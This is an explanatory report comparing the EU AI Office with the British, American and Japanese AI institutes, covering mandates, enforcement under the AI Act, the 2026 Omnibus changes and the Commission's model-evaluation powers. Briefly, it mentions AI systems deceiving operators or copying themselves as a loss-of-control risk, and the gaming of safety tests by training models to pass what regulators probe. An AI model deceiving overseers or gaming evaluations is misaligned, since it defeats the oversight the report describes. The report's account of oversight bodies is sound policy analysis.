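# Mandates of AI oversight bodies: the European AI Office and national AI institutes compared

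## What a mandate consists of, and how these bodies began

The European AI Office and the national AI institutes are public bodies that deal with advanced artificial intelligence. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, and supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Britain, the United States and Japan founded the first institutes in 2023 and 2024. An institute tests AI models and advises its government, and it usually gets access to a model only if the developer agrees. The Office and the institutes differ in what they can make a company do, but analysts often group them together, with some reason, since both work on tests of advanced models and send people to the same international meetings.

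### Subject, tasks and legal powers

People use "mandate" variously to mean the subject a body works on, the tasks it has to do and what it may force others to do. Comparisons go wrong when these meanings are confused, so it is clearer to use "mandate" (or "remit") for the subject and the tasks, and to name the legal powers separately.

The UK government set out the mandate of its AI Safety Institute in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute was to cover the most advanced AI, together with narrower systems that could do serious harm. It had three tasks: to evaluate AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The paper gave it no powers, stating that the institute "is not a regulator" and bears no responsibility for any decision to release a model.

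In its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, the European Commission gave the new AI Office the task of investigating infringements of the AI Act, which had not yet been adopted. The EU's lawmakers had reached a political deal on the Act the month before, but for some months the Office had no law to enforce. The powers came later, with the Act, and strictly speaking they belong to the Commission, because under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, every reference in the Act to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission.

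A regulator has authority, meaning the legal power to demand information, require access, order measures or impose fines, while a technical institute produces knowledge and has to persuade people with it. Technical standards are mostly voluntary, as Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, but they can become binding once lawmakers refer to them in regulation. An institute that helps write a standard may therefore shape the law without having the power to enforce it. The two types can overlap, since the Commission also told the AI Office to develop benchmarks and methods for evaluating models, which is ordinary institute work.

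A body's power also depends on its legal form. A national body answers to one government. In an intergovernmental organisation, the member states keep the power and can refuse actions that do not suit them. E-International Relations' *Introduction to International Governmental Organisations* gives the example of the United Nations' failure to agree on a response to the war in Syria. Members of a supranational organisation, of which the EU is the standard example, have given up power in certain areas and, as Carleton University's teaching material on the EU explains, must obey its decisions there. The Commission's decisions can also bind firms directly, so the AI Office in Brussels matters even to a developer in California.

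### Four fields of work

Nearly everything these bodies do falls into one of four fields.

Research means finding out what AI systems can do, what risks they carry and how to reduce those risks. The British institute, for instance, proposed at its founding to study why evaluators underestimate what a system can do.

Innovation means helping companies and public services build and adopt AI. The Commission gave the AI Office the task of working with startups and other firms on what it calls "innovation ecosystems". The stated purpose is European competitiveness and growth.

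Deployment covers testing before a model's release and supervision after it. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) report in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, let the British institute evaluate Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The Commission charged the AI Office with watching for unforeseen risks from released general-purpose models and responding to alerts from a panel of scientists.

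International engagement means speaking for a government abroad and working with foreign counterparts. For example, the Japan AI Safety Institute's presentation *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024) describes a "crosswalk", a document that shows how Japan's AI guidelines for business relate to the American framework for managing AI risk.

These fields overlap. The same test can be part of research when a body designs it and part of deployment when it is run on a model that a company is about to sell. But the fields differ in how much authority they require. A body can do a lot in research or innovation with money and good staff. Supervision after release is harder when cooperation is voluntary, because the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to cooperate.

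### Models, providers, systemic risk and evaluation

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and a model is the trained component inside it. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

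The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge.

Systemic risk is risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because models with these capabilities reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on these models.

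Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can enter this class in two ways. It may have high-impact capabilities according to suitable technical tools, such as benchmarks, or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. To avoid a dispute over benchmarks every time, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

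Computing power is a rough proxy for capability, but a company can count it before anyone has tested the model. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the best models of the day, which keep improving, while the threshold stays fixed until the European Commission changes it. The Commission must do so when technical progress makes it necessary, for example because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25. For models below the threshold, the Commission lists other grounds for designation, including the number of users and the tools a model can access.

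An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The British government planned its first evaluations in four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons
- effects on society, including biased outputs and manipulation
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- loss of control, for example through a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

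The government added that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for release. It also conceded that evaluations may fail to find the limits of what a system can do. The AI Office, by contrast, can run evaluations when investigating whether a provider has broken the law.

### From a British taskforce to the AI Office

The institutes go back to a British body with a wider remit than its successor. In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after large models such as the one behind ChatGPT. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government presented it mostly as an economic project. The aims were national capability and broad adoption, and the money was to go into infrastructure and purchases for public services, with the first pilots within six months. The announcement also covered safety, in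 large part because ministers thought businesses and the public would not adopt a technology they did not trust.

The emphasis shifted within months. On 7 September ministers changed the body's name to Frontier AI Taskforce, as they told the UK Parliament. On 26 October Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee from the technology secretary, who heads the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government then split the broad remit, which it had tried for about half a year. Safety research and evaluations went to the institute, while finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability in AI stayed in the ministry as policy work.

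The institute's founding paper came out during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries, including China, and the EU agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and said their developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Its agenda included better testing tools and more expertise inside government. Ten countries, not including China, and the EU also met companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government (2023) reported that those present had recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models.

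None of this required companies to hand over their models. The leading developers had promised the taskforce priority access to their systems, but the government could say only that it would "seek" the same access for the institute.

The United States announced its own institute in the week of the summit. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The department wanted it to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, help develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test. Japan followed on 14 February 2024 with an institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-funded body. The economy ministry,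 METI, said in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the institute would examine evaluation standards and methods and work with its British and American counterparts. The Japanese institute said a few months later that it "is not an R&D organization".

The AI Office, by contrast, was created to carry out a law, the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, two years before the British taskforce existed. The decision creating the Office took effect on 21 February 2024, a week after the Japanese launch. The Office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, not an independent agency. It works under that department's annual plan and drew its first officials from staff already there.

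In its decision, the Commission also gave the AI Office "additional tasks" besides enforcement: contributing to the EU's approach to international AI initiatives, supporting the faster development and use of trustworthy AI, and monitoring markets and technology. Less than three months after Britain had separated the promotion of AI from its testing, the Commission combined promotion, testing and enforcement against companies in one office. In July 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, still called the Office's mandate "broader than enforcement alone" in its entry *EU AI Office* (2026).

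### The first institutes as they looked in 2024

By October 2024 seven jurisdictions had an AI institute or something like one. Araujo and colleagues called the British, American and Japanese bodies a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies that concentrated on the safety of advanced AI, left the rest of AI policy to others, and had no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of powers had helped the institutes by sparing them a good deal of bureaucracy and political trouble. Being part of the state also helped, because a company that refused voluntary access risked stronger measures from the government later. If that is right, companies gave access partly under pressure, and that access presumably becomes less secure where legislation becomes less likely.

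On this account, the institutes had three functions: research, standards, and cooperation between governments, companies and scientists. The research included British work on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. For standards, the Americans contributed draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. Evaluations were part of all three functions and central to the institutes' work.

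This picture fits Britain best. Araujo and colleagues note that only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese one expected to draw on tests that others had developed. Three institutes are too few to establish a general type with much confidence, and at that point mostly Britain was carrying out the evaluations central to it.

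The AI Office was not part of the first wave because its mandate was "much broader and stronger", and because it alone had a direct link to a regulatory process. Araujo and colleagues add that it regulates the whole AI market of the EU. This overstates its role, since the Commission's decision left national authorities' powers to supervise AI systems intact.

Araujo and colleagues also record three criticisms of the institutes. One is that they specialise too narrowly, which critics argue for opposing reasons. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argue that developers can game the usual safety tests, that the tests deal poorly with bias and fairness, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects where people use it. Interest groups in the United States object that the focus on safety harms innovation while the country is competing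 with China. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes publish their priorities in order, with reasons. The complaint about bias has some support in the British case. The founding paper committed the institute to evaluating effects on society, but the British evaluations that Araujo and colleagues list concern cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and the evasion of safeguards.

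The institutes also overlap with existing bodies. The International Organization for Standardization already writes AI standards, and the United Nations already gives a seat to China and to the developing countries that had no institute. The institutes risked duplicating one another too, because each ran general evaluations that were not specific to its own country. They could specialise to avoid this, with Japan, for example, concentrating on the governance of computer chips. But Araujo and colleagues are not convinced that all duplication is waste, and see a second institute as a possible extra line of defence. The institutes do have the advantage of speed. Fort notes that international standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years, which is very slow for AI.

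For a comparison with the AI Office, the most serious criticism of the institutes is their closeness to industry. An institute that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, and a government that can point to voluntary testing may feel less pressure to legislate. Araujo and colleagues recommend that the institutes be open about their work, and would leave regulation to other agencies so that an institute can cooperate with companies more easily. But they also see a case for putting technical expertise and regulatory capacity in a single agency, which could produce sounder rules, and they leave the choice open. The Commission did something close to this when it set up the AI Office.

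Araujo and colleagues called their account a simplified snapshot, and parts of it are now out of date. Britain's body is now the AI Security Institute and belongs to the Cabinet Office, while the American one has replaced "safety" in its name with "standards and innovation". They thought a second wave with more interest in innovation might come, but expected it in France and developing countries rather than among the existing institutes.

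## The European AI Office: its tasks and what is left to member states

The AI Office's first internal structure, with five departments and two advisers, was to take effect on 16 June 2024, according to Euronews (2024). The Office was to have 140 staff, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit. In May 2026 the European Commission's *European AI Office* page listed more than 125 people in six units, so the Office may still have been short of 140. The news site Transformer, in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, blames the hiring difficulties on low pay, slow procedures and pressure to have every member state represented.

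The AI Office is due to gain more staff. At the end of July 2026, ABC News reported an expansion of 38 people in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Cypriot newspaper Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, reported about 40 further posts during 2027, all in the compliance and safety units. Those two units had 71 staff in total at the time, probably a little over half of the Office. The other four units mostly handle funding, promotion or coordination.

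The Commission's page gives no budget for the Office. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, add a paragraph that entitles the Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, 2026). This entitlement is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum. Fines relating to the AI systems the Office supervises go into the general EU budget, so the Office cannot fund itself from them, but it may charge a company that breaks the rules on those systems for the full cost of the investigation.

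### What the units do

Two units handle supervision. The Regulation and Compliance unit tries to ensure that the AI Act is applied the same way across the EU, and according to EUbusiness it also contributes to investigations and sanctions. The AI Safety unit identifies systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models, as well as ways to reduce and test for those risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* describes the compliance unit as the one that works closely with member states and the safety unit as the one that deals with model evaluations.

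Much of this work is writing. The Office drafts guidelines and detailed rules, and draws up codes of practice with developers and scientists. The Omnibus also requires it to produce a questionnaire for organisations that must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. A service desk answers companies' questions about the Act.

The Office also has ways of hearing about problems that do not depend on its asking a company. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists three channels:

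- a complaint tool, for anyone who suspects a breach by the provider of a system that the Office supervises
- a whistleblower tool, for people who work with providers
- a channel for "downstream" companies, which build products on someone else's model and want to report the model's provider

The last of these may prove the most useful for model rules, because a downstream company uses the model every day and needs its documentation to build a product.

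Several units handle research. Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and development and coordinates GenAI4EU, a programme to find new uses for generative AI in public services and 14 industrial sectors, such as manufacturing and aerospace. The AI for Societal Good unit works with partners abroad on subjects such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, according to Digital Watch's *EU launches AI Office to regulate AI development*. The unit for AI in Health and Life Science was added after the original five and has presumably taken over some of the medical work.

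None of these research tasks requires power over a company. They are more like the work of a research funder than that of the British institute, which studies the risks of advanced models itself. The institute's closest equivalent in Brussels is the AI Safety unit.

### Innovation tasks in practice

The unit for AI Innovation and Policy Coordination follows trends in AI, tries to encourage investment, and supports testing and sandboxes. The Commission uses the phrase "innovation ecosystems" for several different kinds of help.

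AI factories give companies computing power. A notice from ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes them as relying on world-class supercomputers to help start-ups and small firms develop AI. ICAEW's *European Union launches new AI Office* mentions two other kinds of support: testing and experimentation facilities, where developers try out products in realistic conditions, and digital innovation hubs, which help companies adopt new technology. The Office's role in this support is mostly to advise companies and make these facilities easier to access.

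A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time before release. The company and the authority first agree on a plan, and the tests may include real-world conditions. Under the Omnibus, every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or with other countries. The AI Office may, but need not, set up another at EU level. That sandbox can cover only the AI systems the Office supervises, and the Office must give priority to start-ups and other small and mid-sized firms.

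Other tasks are closer to industrial policy. Companies in the voluntary AI Pact exchange experience with the Commission and prepare for their duties under the Act before those duties apply. The Apply AI Alliance brings AI providers together with industry, researchers and public bodies, and an observatory is to track AI's effects on particular sectors. These initiatives support two wider programmes, the AI Continent action plan of April 2025 and the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which aim to promote growth and wider use of AI, especially by smaller firms.

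The AI Act itself provides for some of the Office's promotional work. Its opening article, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists "measures to support innovation" directly after the rules on surveillance and enforcement. However, programmes such as GenAI4EU go well beyond what the Act requires.

The Office has an adviser for international engagement but no dedicated unit. It promotes the EU's approach abroad, works with similar institutions, including in the International Network, and supports the negotiation and application of international agreements. Political leadership comes from above the Office. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised to keep seeking a global agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The EU also supports a proposal from Finland and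 Norway for an international body to watch over AI safety. Another 20 countries have signed it.

### Who takes the decisions

The Act treats the AI Office and the Commission as the same body, so formal decisions are Commission decisions. The Omnibus makes the Office responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they reach the market, but still names "the Commission" as the one that delegates those checks to outside testing bodies.

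Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that the Commission itself fines the providers of general-purpose models and makes their promises legally binding. The Commission acts through its 27 commissioners, one from each member state, who decide as a group and can delegate routine matters. The Office's staff investigate and draft. Above them are the head of the Office, the leadership of the directorate-general for digital policy, the commissioner in charge and, finally, all the commissioners together. Each of these levels can stop or change a case before it becomes a decision.

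An independent agency would normally decide individual cases itself. The Act requires national authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias, but the EU-level supervisor works under politicians who also propose laws and negotiate on trade. One advantage is that a commissioner can give a case against a large American company more political backing than an agency director can. But the same commissioner may also have reasons to delay the case that are unrelated to the model.

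Outside the Commission, only judges can overrule its decisions, and national governments have no veto over individual cases. The Omnibus gives the EU's Court of Justice full power to cancel, reduce or increase fines over AI systems. If inspectors need a national judge's permission to enter a building, that judge may check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary.

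The Commission has drafted a regulation on how the Office should conduct proceedings over AI systems, but the procedure is not yet settled. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has commented on the draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

### The Board, the Scientific Panel and the advisers

Several bodies advise the Office, and none of them can give it orders.

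The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' own privacy regulator, attend as observers. The Board coordinates national authorities, shares expertise and issues guidance. Its opinions carry the most weight when the Commission judges whether a code of practice is good enough. The Commission must then take "utmost account" of the Board's view, which means it must consider the opinion seriously and explain its decision, but doesn't have to follow the opinion.

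The Commission selects the 60 independent experts who make up the Scientific Panel. The panel held its first meeting only around the time enforcement began in August 2026. Its most important tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk. As Christoph explains, an alert can lead the Office to evaluate the model, and the Office can appoint panel members to do it. Unlike the Board, the panel can initiate this process, but the Commission decides whether to evaluate the model. National authorities can also ask the panel for help, and may have to pay for it.

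The 2024 plan for the Office included a lead scientific adviser. In August 2026 the European Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, to the post. The Commission says the adviser's task is to support scientific work on general-purpose models, including both testing and "innovation and adoption", so the post covers promoting AI as well as supervising it. The adviser has no separate power to open a case or order a test.

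An Advisory Forum represents industry, start-ups, researchers and civil society. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office reported to the forum on enforcement, innovation, and developments such as incidents and the automation of AI research.

### Who enforces which rules

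In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) calls the Act's enforcement system a hybrid model. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities handle most enforcement against AI systems, the products that people use. This table lists the exceptions.

| What the rules apply to | Who enforces them against the provider |
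|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model | The AI Office, with exceptions for certain sectors |
| Systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |
| Systems for the EU's own institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
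| All other AI systems | National market surveillance authorities |

Each member state needs two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. After sale, a market surveillance authority can demand documents, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page. The authority also accepts complaints from the public.

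The EU had reasons to supervise general-purpose models from Brussels. Data protection law relies on national regulators, and Christoph argues that differences between them have slowed its enforcement, because some have too few resources and apply the law inconsistently. A general-purpose model reaches all 27 countries, so it would make little sense for each of them to build a team capable of testing it. For a system that ranks job applicants or monitors a power grid, an authority that knows the sector and speaks the language has an advantage. But Marcelin reports researchers' concern that the decentralised part of the Act, which is the larger part, could be enforced unevenly.

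### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and shifted some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. The 2024 Act had already let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had built both the system and its model. The amended Article 75 makes this competence exclusive and extends it to systems and models built by separate companies within one group. Without the extension, a company could have put its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another, and a national authority would have supervised the chatbot.

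ChatGPT clearly falls under the AI Office's supervision because OpenAI builds it on its own models. A start-up's recruitment tool that runs on an OpenAI model remains under the national authority's supervision, although the Commission supervises the underlying model.

Four groups of systems stay national even when one company built both model and system:

- systems related to products under EU product legislation, such as toys and medical devices
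- high-risk systems in critical infrastructure
- certain systems that law enforcement bodies, border authorities or financial institutions provide
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice

The Omnibus justifies these exceptions mainly on the grounds that such sectors already have specialised supervisors. The first exception will probably matter most, because AI companies increasingly sell to hospitals and manufacturers. The third looks narrow, since it applies only where, for example, a bank or its group has built both a general-purpose model and the system that uses it, and very few have.

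The second large group is AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act. For these systems, it doesn't matter who built the model, and the four exceptions do not apply. The Commission already supervises these platforms under the Digital Services Act, so one institution now oversees both the platform and its AI. The first check on these systems is the risk assessment and audit that the Digital Services Act already requires of the platform. Under the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, officials may use information from one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so a platform could refuse to let two Commission teams share evidence.

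The Office has exclusive competence over providers, but over deployers (organisations that use a system in their work) only if they belong to the same company or group as the provider. An employer that uses ChatGPT to screen applicants is therefore supervised by its national authority, while OpenAI is supervised by the Office. If the screening is discriminatory, both authorities may have to establish whether the product or its use is at fault.

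EU lawmakers tried to deal with this by giving the Office and national authorities duties towards each other. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the Office's control can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must take "utmost account" of it and reply within four months, either announcing action or explaining why it won't act. National authorities must help with inspections on their territory. Providers report serious incidents with high-risk systems to the Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. The Office must warn the national authority before it takes a system off that country's market.

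A national authority can therefore press the Commission for an answer but cannot force it to act. Four months is also a long time for a harmful chatbot to stay online. But a small member state would have struggled to investigate the largest AI companies by itself, so it has given up a power it might rarely have used.

### How far member states have got

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before that date. In March 2026, Marcelin counted only eight of 27 countries on the Commission's list of single points of contact. Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, describes such a contact point in *Single Point of Contact* as the central address for the AI Office and other countries' authorities. The list still had eight entries in April, and the European Commission marked three of them (Luxembourg,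 Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting final adoption at home.

A later count by the Future of Life Institute, dated 17 June 2026, covers more than contact points. Nine member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Twelve had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two. Six had designated neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. The Commission's April list of eight states measured something different, so the rise to nine is not really progress. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta had designated both authorities but were missing from the April list, while Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain were on it before they had designated both. By either measure, only about a third of member states were ready many months after the deadline.

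The large countries were no further along than the others. Germany's government adopted a bill in February 2026 that would give the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates networks such as telecommunications and energy, but parliament had not yet passed it in June. France had a legislative proposal, and the lower house of Poland's parliament had just approved one.

Countries have also chosen different structures. Cyprus gives every role to its communications commissioner. Italy uses its cybersecurity agency for market surveillance, and Poland plans a new commission. Ireland has spread the work over about 15 existing bodies, and Euronews (2025) reported that in September 2025 its government presented the country as one of the few that were fully ready. Spreading the work lets regulators oversee the sectors they already know, but a company whose product is used in several sectors may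 have to deal with several regulators. In Hungary the market surveillance authority is a government minister, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement of independence.

Even the status of a single country can be unclear. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark as complete because a law in force since August 2025 names the Agency for Digital Government and two other bodies. But the Danish newspaper B.T., in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), reported on 6 August 2026 that Denmark had not named a national supervisor and that people had nowhere to complain. The 2025 law may not cover the duties to label AI content that came into force on 2 August 2026, but this is only a guess. The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, writes that member states did comply with their duty to notify authorities.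 Its figure probably includes the many regulators that already check ordinary products, and gives little indication of which authorities have the staff to examine an AI system.

The delays matter because national authorities already have rules to enforce, although their heaviest work is still to come. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. But most of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, including the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent followed on 2 December 2026. An employee in a country without an authority has no market surveillance body at home to complain to about a banned system, and the AI Office can act against the provider only if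 it supervises that system. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a government that has missed the deadline, but such cases usually take years.

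## How the EU enforces its rules on general-purpose models

The Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so delays in the member states do not delay enforcement. Providers have had to follow the rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR notes an exception for models that were on the market before August 2025, whose providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because developers often replace their leading models, the exception mostly concerns older models that people still use.

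### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and with what results, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act
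- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise and respect a rights holder's refusal to allow data mining
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office

The documentation matters most for enforcement. A company must keep a record of its tests even if no one has asked for it, so the Office can begin an inquiry by requesting that record.

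Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties only if they release the model under a free licence and publish its architecture and its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

*Article 55* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks to find its weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. They must also report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to the European Commission's FAQ entry *The Commissions’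 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a company must also notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models.

Much of Article 55 is vague. It doesn't say how many days a company has to report an incident or list acceptable tests. EU lawmakers kept the wording broad so that the law would not go out of date with each new model, but companies need to know what will satisfy the regulator.

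### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is meant to fill this gap. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), Europe's standards bodies would normally supply the technical detail, but they can take years. The AI Office instead organised an eleven-month drafting process, led by thirteen scientists, in which more than 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. The resulting code has three chapters.

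The transparency chapter gives providers a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter has five measures on matters such as how a provider's software collects text from websites. A provider that follows them can show that it meets the AI Act's copyright rules, but a court may still find that it infringed someone's copyright.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider first writes a framework that describes how it will identify and reduce risks and sets thresholds for unacceptable risk. At fixed points during development, it tests the model and compares the results with those thresholds. It then decides for itself whether to release the model, add safeguards or stop. The AI Office receives a report on the model at the time of release or shortly afterwards. The Code also requires a process for reporting incidents and, in some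 circumstances, an external evaluation.

The drafters expected this chapter of the Act to cover between 5 and 15 providers at any one time. In July 2025, about 33 models were above the Act's computing threshold, which Soder and Prović see as a discrepancy. But one company can provide several of those models, so the chapter may not cover many more providers than the drafters expected.

Most of the leading developers have signed the code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code.

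Signing the Code changes how the Commission treats a provider in three ways. First, a signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while Meta, and xAI on transparency and copyright, must propose other adequate means and have the Commission assess them. Second, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories. Christoph reports that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Third, the Commission must take a company's promises under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but the Act does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. Presumably a company that kept its promises would pay less, but one that signed and then broke them might be shown little leniency.

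The Commission still has the same legal powers over signatories as over other providers. Only a harmonised European standard, once there is one, will create a legal presumption that a provider complies.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation that providers have to keep and any additional information it needs to judge whether they comply. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

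The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company. The panel has to give good reasons and show that it needs the information for its own work. The Commission decides whether to send the request, since the panel can't write to a company itself.

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests information, access to a model, or changes. Before an access request, the dialogue is meant to help the office learn about the company's internal tests and safeguards, which could make the request unnecessary or more focused.

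The Act provides for structured dialogues, which have legal effects. For example, an invitation to one restarts the Commission's time limit for imposing a fine, and promises a company makes during the dialogue can become binding. The "technical compliance dialogues" that the AI Office has held with providers since 2025 are, by contrast, informal talks about how a company assesses and reduces risk.

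### Evaluation and access

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the Commission two grounds for evaluating a model. The first is to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information from earlier requests is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risk in the most capable models, and for this the Office does not have to request documents first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board but doesn't need its approval.

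An alert from the Scientific Panel is the most obvious trigger for an investigation of systemic risk. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), Springlex's copy of the EU's rules for the panel, requires at least a simple majority of members to support an alert, or 31 votes on a 60-member panel. This protects companies from an alert backed by only one expert, but the panel may need some time to reach a majority. The Office can also start an evaluation without an alert.

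Under the Act, the Commission may request access to a model through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other software send requests to a model, and this access resembles what a paying customer gets. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for cases about models, goes much further by letting the Commission demand a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

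The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the company would learn what the regulator was looking for and could train the model to pass. National institutes have to negotiate for such conditions, and a company can refuse them.

Independent experts may carry out the evaluation for the Commission. The Commission checks whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and reviews any contracts between them from at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, giving reasons. These rules may be hard to apply. Christoph describes the pool of people who can evaluate the most advanced models as very thin, and many of them have presumably worked for AI companies or been paid by them. The Commission would have few candidates unless it read the rules loosely, which would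 invite objections.

### Measures and binding commitments

*Article 93* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request three kinds of measures from providers. It can ask a provider to comply with Article 53 or with Article 54, which requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. It can also ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores any of these requests risks a fine.

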